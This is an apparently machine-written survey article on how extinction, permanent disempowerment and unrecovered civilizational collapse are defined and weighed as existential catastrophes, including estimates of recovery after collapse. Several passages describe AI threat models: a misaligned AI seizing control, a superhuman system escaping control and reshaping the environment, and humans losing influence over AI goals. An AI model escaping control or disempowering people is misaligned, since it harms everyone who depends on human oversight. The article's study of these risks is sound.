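# Extinction, permanent disempowerment and unrecovered collapse as distinct catastrophes in the economics of AI risk

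## Existential catastrophe and human extinction

Economists who model advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. People who study AI risk also fear outcomes in which humanity survives. It might never recover from a collapse, live in comfort with no say over where civilization goes, or fall under a regime that nobody can ever remove.

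Extinction, permanent disempowerment and unrecovered collapse are all called existential catastrophes, meaning events or processes that permanently destroy most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover or cope. A stolen car is a personal, "endurable" loss, while a life sentence is personal and "terminal", his word for anything that kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is a terminal risk to everyone, one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be horrible but would fall outside the definition, because humanity could eventually recover.

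Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both halves of the definition and added that the extinction must be premature. Humanity cannot outlast the physical limits of the universe, and a species that realizes most of its potential before dying out has suffered no catastrophe in this sense. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), an interview about his book of the same name. Ord considers all the futures that people could still bring about and defines humanity's potential as the value of the best ones realistically within reach. Extinction reduces that set to a single future with no human choices left in it, while an irrevocable collapse reduces it to a few poor futures.

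### Bostrom's four classes and Ord's three types

Bostrom's 2013 classification is based on humanity's progress towards "technological maturity", the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, instead classifies catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilization intact but stuck in a terrible form.

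| Class (2013) | What happens | Nearest type (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity: it collapses for good, levels off, or goes through collapse and recovery again and again | Unrecoverable collapse, or dystopia where a regime enforces the levelling-off |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is irremediably bad or bound to degenerate | Unrecoverable dystopia, if people are still there |
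| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity in good shape, and later events ruin its prospects | No type of its own |

The older classification, from 2002, used different names. A "bang" is sudden extinction, and a "crunch" is stagnation. In a "shriek", humanity's successors attain only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization slowly loses the things people value.

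None of these lists has an entry for humans losing control to AI. Bostrom's 2013 scheme would class that outcome as stagnation if technology stops advancing, and as flawed realization if the machines go on to reach technological maturity. Ord's would class it as a dystopia, provided the resulting world has little value. That condition matters to economists because, as Bostrom points out, extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, whereas calling a realization flawed requires a judgement about what is valuable. A growth model can represent extinction and stagnation through population and output, but it has no variable for flawed realization unless the modeller adds one.

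### Three questions about the state of the world

The more recent *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could do damage on the scale of civilization, distinguishes the three outcomes without referring to technological maturity. Human extinction means that no people are left alive. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that civilization has lost, and cannot regain, the capacities it needs for a viable future. Permanent human disempowerment means that people permanently lack meaningful influence over where civilization is heading.

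Collapse and permanent disempowerment can occur separately or together. Survivors of a collapse may run their own villages but have no advanced civilization to influence. A population may be rich and healthy, with its hospitals and power stations intact, but have no means of changing the goals of the AI systems that direct them. This kind of disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, since people could hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any of them back. A society may also rebuild its industry after a collapse but remain permanently disempowered.

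For the same reason, the three outcomes do not form a single scale of severity. A war that kills billions but leaves survivors a workable way to rebuild civilization is worse than disempowerment by death count, but it may be a much smaller loss for the long-term future. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of the world with a list of three descriptors (survival, capacity, agency) and warn against reading the list as a measure of severity, because the descriptors need not share a unit. Ranking the outcomes therefore requires a judgment about how much each is worth.

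The overlap also affects how the risks combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some AI failure carries a 2% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of permanently lost capacity (collapse) and a 10% chance of permanently lost influence (disempowerment). Extinction entails both other losses, so the 5% and the 10% each include its 2%. The chance that at least one of the three occurs is then 10% if every collapse also ends human influence, and 13% if collapse and disempowerment never coincide among survivors. Adding the three risks gives 17%, and multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome gives a total risk of about 16% (1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90), both of which are too high. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that the multiplication requires the outcomes to be independent, which nobody has reason to assume.

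The scheme does not fully cover cases where values or regimes become entrenched. Under a permanent human dictator, some people have great influence and the rest have none, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not say how influence must be spread among people to count as humanity's. Value lock-in, in which later generations cannot revise an entrenched set of values or regime, therefore needs its own definition.

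### Permanence and probability

All of these definitions depend on the word "permanent", which is hard to apply to an event that has only just happened. If survivors of a collapse have a 5% chance of rebuilding, they have not yet lost civilization for good. The 5% describes what an observer knows about whether they will rebuild. Three centuries without recovery would not show that the loss was permanent either. Sienicki and Sienicki instead ask for evidence that explains why recovery would remain out of reach.

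Defining existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential causes problems when recovery is unlikely but possible. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent other existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so the takeover would not meet that definition. The paper instead defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The takeover qualifies as soon as it happens. If the chance of escape later disappears, humanity loses most of the remaining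 expected value and suffers a second existential catastrophe.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on how "potential" is defined. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, the takeover barely reduces it, since the dictatorship could still be overthrown. If it means the value of the future that actually occurs, there is about a 99% chance that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but nobody at the time can be certain. If it means expected value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe from the first day.

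Her condition can take the form of an inequality. Let $E$ be the expected value of the future on present evidence, $E_C$ its expected value if event $C$ were to happen, and $E_X$ its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe when

$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X)$$

where $\alpha$ is some large fraction. Greaves allows that 90% and 50% are both reasonable choices. To see what hangs on it, set $E$ at 100 and $E_X$ at zero, and suppose that the dictatorship is worth nothing while it lasts and that an overthrow restores the full 100. A 1% chance of overthrow means a loss of 99, which passes either test. A 20% chance means a loss of 80, which is an existential catastrophe at 50% and falls short of one at 90%.

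Greaves refined the condition in response to two further cases. In the first, the dictators' AI has secretly made the regime impossible to remove, and the public later finds out. Everyone's expectations for the future fall sharply, but the takeover caused the damage, not the discovery. $E_C$ therefore has to express how things would go as a result of $C$, rather than what $C$ would reveal about how things already stand. Greaves does this with "counterfactual imaging", a technique borrowed from decision theory. In the second case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, but the harm is temporary, so Greaves would exclude the case by requiring permanence. Her preferred definition is therefore the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

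The choice between these definitions matters less than it might seem for comparing AI policies. Suppose a collapse has a 5% chance of recovery, and the future is worth nothing without recovery. Under the outcome-based definition, the collapse has a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe, while under the expected-value definition it is certainly one and destroys 95% of the future's value. The expected loss is the same. The outcome-based definition is still more useful for examining economic models, because it keeps the chance of recovery as a separate number that researchers can debate, whereas the expected-value definition already includes that chance in deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges another limitation of the inequality. It compares events with premature extinction, so it picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself very bad.

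### Human extinction, strictly defined

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. This definition clearly classifies awkward cases, although in some of them the classification leaves it mostly unclear what humanity has lost.

A catastrophe that leaves a few thousand people alive out of eight billion kills more than 99.999% of humanity without causing extinction, though extinction may follow later. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humans living in stone-age conditions might or might not be hardier than other animal species. If the survivors' descendants die out after some centuries, the extinction dates from then, but the existential catastrophe may well date from the original disaster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord separate the two in the same way, using the example of a regime that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills its last subjects. The eruption causes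 the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the harm to humanity's prospects. Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody depends on what the survivors of the first war could go on to do.

A population that is alive but can no longer have children is not yet extinct. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes *going* extinct, which describes this population, from *being* extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even "going extinct" depends on assumptions, because technology might restore reproduction before the last person dies. The case is remote (Bostrom left gradual loss of fertility off his 2002 list of likely causes), but it shows that humanity can lose its long-term potential before it goes extinct. If the infertility is incurable, that potential is lost on the day it strikes, but the people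 alive then may still have decades ahead of them, including some good years. A formula that set welfare to zero from that day would be correct for the distant future but would omit the welfare of those people.

Humanity could go extinct in the strict sense without the loss that concerns people, because its descendants might belong to another species. If humans evolve, or alter themselves genetically, until no *Homo sapiens* is left, the species is extinct, but few writers in this field would mourn that for its own sake. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, on the grounds that the biological species concept does not necessarily match anything people have reason to value. Bostrom thinks such a transformation could be very desirable, and that permanently ruling it out might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves also drops the species boundary but requires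 the successors to be sentient as well as intelligent. Ord speaks of "humanity or our rightful heirs", which includes some successors but not all. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord noted that "Earth-originating intelligent life" would technically include a new intelligent species that evolved long after humans had died out, and Ord did not want to count that as humanity's survival.

AI successors are the most important case here, and the wide definition gives no single answer to it. If machines replace people entirely, humans are extinct by the strict definition. By Bostrom's definition, Earth-originating intelligent life continues, and the question becomes what kind of life it is. If the machines lack consciousness, the future could be wealthy and capable with nobody there to enjoy it. Bostrom classes that as a flawed realization, which is still an existential catastrophe but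 in a different category from extinction. Ord would count artificial heirs if they could fulfil the potential that humans have, but would not count heirs of very little value. Greaves adds that even machines without sentience might create great numbers of other beings with good lives, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

Torres, writing in Salon (2023), named three kinds of human extinction. "Terminal extinction" is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. "Final extinction" is terminal extinction with no successors to take our place. "Normative extinction" occurs when we have successors but they lack some attribute or capacity they ought to have. If unconscious machines replaced us, that would be terminal but not final extinction, and it would also be normative extinction to anyone who thinks our successors ought to be conscious.

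The definition of "extinction" has practical consequences. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, treats extinction as neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. A misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human interests) might take control and create a future of almost no value, yet conserve *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas. Conversely, an AI takeover that killed every human would leave a civilization of human origin in existence. The paper concludes that a person who cared only about the survival of human-originating civilization would have no reason to work on AI alignment. This surprising result is a good reason to keep the strict definition of "extinction", which leaves open what AI successors would be worth. An economist who assigns zero welfare to a world without humans has assumed, perhaps unintentionally,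 that those successors would be worth nothing.

### What sets extinction apart

Economists find strict extinction convenient partly because it is permanent without any further assumption. To claim that civilization has collapsed for good, or that people have lost control for good, is also to predict that the survivors and their descendants will never recover, whereas extinction leaves no survivors. Another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years for which the earth may stay habitable, but Bostrom thinks this is very far from certain, and less likely still if the same catastrophe also killed the great apes.

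Extinction leaves no one whose welfare could be counted. A modeller can therefore multiply future human welfare by a survival term, which is one while humanity exists and zero afterwards, without describing life after the catastrophe. This method is not enough for collapse or disempowerment, because people in those worlds still have incomes, life expectancies and perhaps a long future, and the modeller has to estimate how well they fare.

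On some theories of value, there are conditions much worse than nonexistence, so assigning extinction a value of zero does not make it the worst possible outcome. A permanent dystopia could rank below extinction, but a model with only two outcomes cannot represent this. Philosophers also disagree about how bad extinction is. If the goodness of a world is the sum of all the welfare in it, it follows naturally that early extinction is enormously bad. Greaves notes that this is much less clear on "person-affecting" approaches, which tie the badness of an outcome to the people it is bad for, or on views that put relieving suffering far ahead of creating happiness.

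Despite these conveniences, a claim of extinction carries a heavier burden of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilization and that collapse does not imply extinction. People live scattered across the planet, and some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others. An argument for extinction that starts from AI wrecking the world's institutions must therefore identify a further mechanism that would reach every survivor, and explain why intervention and adaptation would both fail.

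ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviewed the proposed causes by whether they could eliminate virtually all humans across the whole range of environments they inhabit and leave the remainder unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Few of them come close. One modelling team cited in the review estimated that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, which would still leave about three billion. By another estimate in the review, epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but some people survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible pathway by which a natural pandemic would be the primary cause of human extinction, and calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats in combination.

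Isolated groups can wait out a war or an epidemic, but they may not be able to wait out an AI catastrophe. In the AI scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to extinction, a superhuman system escapes control and keeps acting, for example by modifying the earth's environment on a large scale, without regard for whether people survive. The system could kill remote survivors even if it didn't target them, which would explain how extinction could happen although people are widely dispersed. This explanation holds only if such a system is built, escapes control and keeps the means to act for long enough, and AI researchers disagree about how likely that is.

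Predictions of extinction and of unrecovered collapse need different evidence. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would be left, but doesn't need a separate argument that the loss would be permanent. An unrecovered collapse could leave millions alive, so anyone who predicts one has to explain why none of the survivors' descendants would build an advanced civilization again, even over thousands of years.

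## Civilizational collapse without recovery

Joseph Tainter, cited by Sabin Roman in *Theories and Models*, defines collapse as a society's rapid loss of much of its established social and political complexity. The western Roman Empire collapsed in this sense while civilization continued elsewhere. A global collapse has a higher threshold. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, counts only events in which nearly all of the world's critical systems fail together for more than six months. These systems are industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. The video channel A Happier World, summarizing a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), instead defines collapse as society losing the ability to make most industrial technology.

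Neither test distinguishes a long collapse, in which the survivors' descendants regain an advanced civilization after centuries or millennia, from an unrecovered collapse, in which they never do. The difference is enormous for the long-term future. A collapse of 10,000 years would be a calamity for some 400 generations, but it would last only a hundred-thousandth of the billion years for which the earth may stay habitable.

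Bostrom treats unrecovered collapse as one of several kinds of permanent stagnation. In plateauing, progress stops, perhaps somewhat above today's level, for example because a stable global regime blocks new technology. People could still keep their hospitals and incomes. In recurrent collapse, people repeatedly rebuild civilization and lose it again, until humanity goes extinct.

"Recovery" also needs a definition. MichaelA (2020), in *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, points out that a society might regain its economic output without regaining its political institutions or values, so the odds of recovery depend on which of these count. They also depend on how much must be regained. Read literally, Ord's "world without civilization" excludes a world that has cities and farms but never regains industry, whereas Bostrom's definition includes it because most modern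 capabilities never return. Someone who thinks farming would return but industry might not could therefore call unrecovered collapse very unlikely or fairly likely, depending on the definition.

Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete global collapse, such as one following a nuclear war, so he thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain what would prevent recovery. He suggests that the catastrophe might permanently destroy a critical resource, that the human gene pool might irreversibly degenerate, or that someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and nobody could then erase that knowledge.

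### Whether the survivors would die out

The survivors of a collapse have to get through the first few decades before anyone can rebuild. Rodriguez imagined three catastrophes of increasing severity and asked whether each would cause human extinction within about a generation.

| Killed at once | Initial survivors | Other damage | People left after the aftermath | Extinction within a generation |
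|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10 to 100 million, if civilization collapses at all | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

Even in the mildest case, a very large number of people would die in the aftermath because food would be scarce. Existing stocks would feed billions of people for several months to a year, and Rodriguez expects violent competition until the population is small enough to live on what remains. The remaining supplies might then last up to a decade or more. People who have never grown food could learn how during this "grace period". One to two billion subsistence farmers already know how, and even if only a small share of them kept their land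 and seed, tens of millions of people would remain.

History offers some evidence against this optimism. The Franklin expedition, more than 100 fit and well-supplied men, died in a region of the Arctic where the Inuit had lived for millennia. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have tools, books and experienced farmers around them. She looked in a best-selling survival handbook for the facts that would have saved such explorers and found almost all of them. Such a handbook would help, although following its instructions while starving would be much harder than reading them.

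In the worst case, survivors might also end up in groups too small to sustain themselves genetically. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. If 800,000 survivors were scattered across the world in groups of ten, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. For groups of 100, the area would be the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She thinks many groups would meet unless fear of disease or violence kept them apart for a generation. Groups below the minimum could also survive, since today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

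Rodriguez's main argument is statistical. If $n$ separate groups each have a probability $q$ of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is $q^n$. If 800,000 survivors are split into 800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With the same failure rate, splitting them into 80 groups of 10,000 raises the risk to 45%, because there are fewer groups. But Rodriguez thinks a group of 10,000 has at most a 90% chance of dying out, which lowers the risk to about 1 in 5,000. For eight groups of 100,000, with her ceiling of 80% each, the risk is just under 17%.

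As Rodriguez says, these numbers depend heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance that a shared threat wipes out every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are, and the 1 in 3,000 becomes about 1 in 20. She considers shared threats unlikely for wars and pandemics, because droughts and epidemics strike regions at different times and nuclear winter would be milder in the Southern Hemisphere.

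Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors (99.999% to 99.9999% of people dead). The guess is rough. By her own record, the least time she spent on a question was about an hour, on natural shocks, and the most was five to ten hours, on survival without modern systems. In one sentence she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the worst case, but this looks like a slip, since she writes "fairly unlikely" in both the summary and the final verdict. The study does not cover a second catastrophe or a slow decline over centuries.

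### Reasons why recovery might fail

If survivors hold on, the collapse is permanent only when something else keeps their descendants from rebuilding. Much of the discussion of what could prevent rebuilding comes from Rodriguez's second study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, written in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022 as an outdated draft.

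Fossil fuel depletion might prevent recovery from a collapse, because Britain industrialized on coal and people have since dug up much of the coal that was easiest to reach. But according to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, surface coal reserves in 2010 still held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than the world took from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half of what the world used between 1800 and 1850. A collapse soon would therefore leave enough coal for another industrial revolution, though a collapse after another century or two of heavy coal use might not. A Happier World gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants.

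The prospects for recovery are worse without fossil fuels. MacAskill (2022) reported that the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of was an essay by Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's research. The essay concluded that it would be difficult to reindustrialize without fossil fuels. Charcoal can substitute for coal and burns hotter, and Brazil and Argentina industrialized at first mainly with hydropower, oil and gas. But both countries could buy machines from places that had already industrialized, which survivors of a global collapse could not do.

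It is less clear whether expensive energy could prevent recovery permanently or would only delay it. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft suggested that costly fuel and minerals could prevent it permanently by keeping economic growth slower than population growth. Every gain in output would then go to feeding more people, and the society would never accumulate the surplus it needs to industrialize.

A shortage of ores would be less of a problem than a shortage of fuel, because survivors could salvage refined metal from the ruins. Sulfur would be harder to find, because miners have exhausted most of the accessible volcanic deposits, but survivors could extract it from pyrite. Rodriguez thinks supplies of phosphorus for fertilizer are ample for several centuries, but a commenter replied that people have already used the easiest deposits and washed much of the phosphorus into lakes and oceans.

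Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since writing the draft, and climate change is the biggest reason. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill is less worried. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes, he finds it hard to see how even severe warming could lead directly to collapse, because rich countries could adapt and temperate regions would suffer much less. According to the notes to his book, even with 15 degrees of warming, heat would kill the main food crops in parts of the tropics but not in North America, Europe or China.

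The two positions are partly compatible. MacAskill's quoted argument is about whether warming could bring down a rich civilization that has irrigation, plant breeders and trade, while Rodriguez is worried about people who have none of these. After the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, several unconnected societies took up farming within a few thousand years of each other. The leading explanation is that farming needs a mild and stable climate. If that's right, a less stable climate could hold survivors back even where the average temperature was tolerable.

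Societies can also lose technical knowledge. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually lost complex tools, and their bone tools had vanished by about 3,500 years ago. The usual explanation is that most students do a little worse than their teachers, and a small population rarely produces the exceptional student who does better. Builders mostly lost the art of concrete until 1824, even though Roman concrete buildings such as the Pantheon were still standing.

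Modern survivors would have books. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 libraries in countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear allies, while MacAskill's notes, from limited data, give at least 230,000. Even if the lower figure is right, it is hard to believe that a war would destroy all written knowledge. Rodriguez also estimates that about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. These libraries matter more for a long collapse, since paper can last for centuries in very dry places. Books are worse at conveying skill, though, and a chemist's or surgeon's practical knowledge could die with the last person who had it.

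A very small population would be slow to regain lost skills and slow to grow. Population growth averaged 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1700, according to MacAskill's notes, and at that rate a population takes about 11,500 years to multiply by a hundred. Rodriguez expects much faster growth because survivors would know about germs, latrines and oral rehydration. That seems reasonable if they also have enough food and want large families. One commenter worried that birth rates might stay below replacement, and another answered that families that had the most children would soon make up most of the population.

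In his notes, MacAskill cautions against assuming that survivors of a catastrophe would cope because their ancestors did in similar numbers. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, the remaining 80 million would match the world population of about 2500 BC. People managed well then, but a society suddenly reduced to that size might not, just as MacAskill was healthy at twenty kilograms when he was six but would die if his weight fell to that now.

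The industrial revolution may have been a lucky accident. Farming arose independently in several places, but industry arose only once, in Britain, and then spread. Some economic historians think that Rome and Song-dynasty China came close and that any large market with enough consumers could have industrialized. Others think it also took abundant resources, or an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. The lack of a second example is only weak evidence that industry is rare, because it spread from Britain before any other region had time to industrialize independently. People in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were nowhere near industry, which is some further evidence that it is rare.

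Survivors would at least know that industry was possible and have broken engines to take apart. They might not want industry back if technology had caused the disaster. Rodriguez doubts that this reluctance would matter for long, because every group on earth would have to keep refusing to rebuild, and any group that changed its mind would gain an advantage.

Civilization might also recover and then collapse again. Bostrom notes that endless repetition would need a peculiar cause, strong enough to destroy civilization every time people rebuild it but never strong enough to drive humanity extinct. He also argues that if many cycles were normal, it would be odd to find ourselves in the first one. Even so, a single collapse would be evidence that civilization is fragile. In an example from MacAskill's notes, someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk of collapse is 1% a century and a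 10% chance that it is 40%, for an average of about 5%. If civilization then collapses, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the 40% estimate from 10% to 82%, and the risk of a second collapse after recovery is about 33%. MacAskill points out that more realistic starting assumptions would give a smaller change. Each cycle would also use up more coal, and Rodriguez is much less sure that resources would suffice for many recoveries than for one or a few.

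### Rodriguez's estimate of the chance of recovery

In her second study, Rodriguez estimates how long recovery would take and how likely humanity is to survive that long. She starts from a scenario in which the survivors' descendants have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, so regaining industry takes up nearly all of the recovery time.

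It took roughly 10,000 years to get from the first farms to the first factories. Rodriguez treats the wait as random, with an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of industrializing is the same in every year. Her central case has an average wait of 10,000 years and a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. In the pessimistic case, Britain was lucky, and only 10% of "re-run histories" would have industrialized as early as ours did. The average wait is then about 90,000 years. (She intended the central case to represent even odds of industrializing by the time that Britain did, but an average of 10,000 years makes that 63% likely. Even odds would require an average of about 14,400 years.)

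She then allows for what survivors would inherit:

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives 2.7 and multiplying the high ones gives 90, hence her "3–90X". Dividing 10,000 years by these numbers gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 years by them gives the pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

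Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, the factor Rodriguez is least certain about. She reasons that norms can survive for millennia and that a medieval society with the scientific method would have advanced much faster. Without that factor, the total multiplier falls to between 0.5 and 9. At the low end, the second industrial revolution would take nearly twice as long as the first.

The ranges also cover less of the uncertainty than they appear to, because they are based only on average waits. An average of 33,000 years is not a worst case, since an exponentially distributed wait with that average has a 5% chance of lasting more than about 99,000 years.

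To turn time into probability, Rodriguez uses an estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. From the long survival of the genus *Homo*, they infer that the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If recovery takes $T$ years, the chance of lasting until then is

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{1}{870{,}000}\right)^T \approx e^{-T/870{,}000}$$

This gives 99.99% for 100 years, which matches the top of her range, and 96.3% for 33,000 years, slightly below the 97% she reports. The answer hardly changes if the wait is random with an average of 33,000 years instead of fixed.

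The extinction rate makes a much larger difference. The same three researchers also used the record of *Homo sapiens* alone, which is shorter and therefore allows higher rates. On that evidence, the annual risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Applying the formula to all three rates gives these chances of lasting until recovery:

| Annual risk of natural extinction | 100 years | 1,000 years | 3,700 years | 33,000 years |
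|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 95.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 in 14,000 | 99.3% | 93.1% | 76.8% | 9.5% |

Rodriguez's table includes the highest rate and gives a 32% chance of surviving 33,000 years at that rate, but the formula gives 9.5%. Since all three rates are upper limits, the bottom row is extremely pessimistic. The lower rows are still somewhat relevant, because a few scattered bands could be easier to wipe out than the populations whose survival the estimates are based on.

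A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes humans will industrialize unless natural extinction comes first. In this model, a lack of coal, a permanently hostile climate or a food trap can delay industrialization but can't make it impossible. Let $s$ be the chance that the survivors' descendants would ever industrialize, given unlimited time. The chance of recovery is then roughly $s \times P$, and Rodriguez's range is the special case in which $s$ is 100%. If $s$ were 80%, her range would fall to about 77–80%, and further work on natural extinction would hardly change it. The calculation also omits new wars, engineered diseases and the possibility, covered by her first study, that the survivors die out within decades.

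So 97% to 99.99% is an estimate of the chance that humanity would avoid natural extinction while it waits, and a poor estimate of the chance that civilization would return. Rodriguez no longer endorses it. In a notice at the top of the draft, she warns that parts of it are probably "substantially wrong" and says she now considers technological stagnation somewhat more likely, but she gives no new number.

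### Other estimates of recovery

In Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), the researcher Florian Jehn estimated how long recovery would take if leftover knowledge and equipment didn't speed it up. He divided the path from hunting and gathering to industry into three steps and estimated the typical length of each. The first, to settled farming, takes about 2,000 years, based partly on a study of radiocarbon dates in which most prehistoric population declines lasted 100 to 500 years and the longest lasted 2,000. The second, to a complex pre-industrial state, takes about 2,500 years, the typical growth period in 23 historical records of social complexity. The third, to industry, takes about 500 years, judging by how quickly workers left farming after 1500. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

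Jehn's estimate of 8,500 years falls between Rodriguez's best guess and the top of her pessimistic range. With the lowest extinction rate, her formula would give a 99% chance of recovery if it took that long. Jehn, unlike Rodriguez, does not consider recovery nearly assured. His estimate describes how long each step takes if conditions are good and the step actually happens. He thinks it likely that people would return to pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years, provided the collapse has not ruined the environment, but he calls anything beyond that quite uncertain. Industrialization has happened only once, and the next attempt would begin in a different environment.

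Commenters on Rodriguez's draft disagreed widely about how fast recovery would be. One guessed that survivors would be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years of most collapses, which another called "incredibly optimistic". A third guessed that recovery would take about 200 years even from hunting and gathering, with one century to reach something like ancient Athens and another for a society like Athens to copy the machines and diagrams around it. On this view, most of the time in the original history went into invention, which survivors could skip.

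MacAskill is also optimistic. According to A Happier World's summary of his chapter, he thinks humanity would probably recover from losing 99% of its people, though it could take centuries. The summary's historical examples are encouraging, but they are far less severe than a 99% loss. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the continent's population recovered in two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. Both places had a functioning world outside them, and no event in history has killed more than 20% of humanity. Recovery was much slower in the city of Rome, which took about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak.

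Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, concluded in a comment on the video that extinction following a collapse and permanent collapse are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule out either. He is more interested in which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. By that standard, a society could rebuild every factory and still have lost a large part of its potential. Another commenter on Rodriguez's draft had similar concerns and guessed that global catastrophes of this kind would reduce humanity's long-term potential by on the order of 10%. That figure includes the effect of worse values that people might later build into AI, so it can't be compared directly with her probability.

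These opinions are not all independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. MacAskill gave Rodriguez guidance on the project, her research drew heavily on conversations with Dartnell and Belfield, and, according to a comment under MichaelA's post, some of her work went into MacAskill's book.

MichaelA proposed building a model of recovery and asking roughly five risk researchers to estimate each input, mainly to find out where they disagreed. A sceptic replied that the assumptions would determine almost the entire result and that the uncertainty would be massive. MichaelA conceded much of this but thought the exercise might still show which inputs mattered most. He later took another job and never carried it out. The calculation above supports both of them in a way, because the formula is simple but provides almost no information about $s$, the number people disagree about.

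### When AI causes the collapse

Rodriguez built her scenarios around pandemics, wars and asteroids, all of which end. A nuclear winter, for instance, lasts up to about ten years. An AI system that caused a collapse might keep operating afterward, as in the extinction scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh describes.

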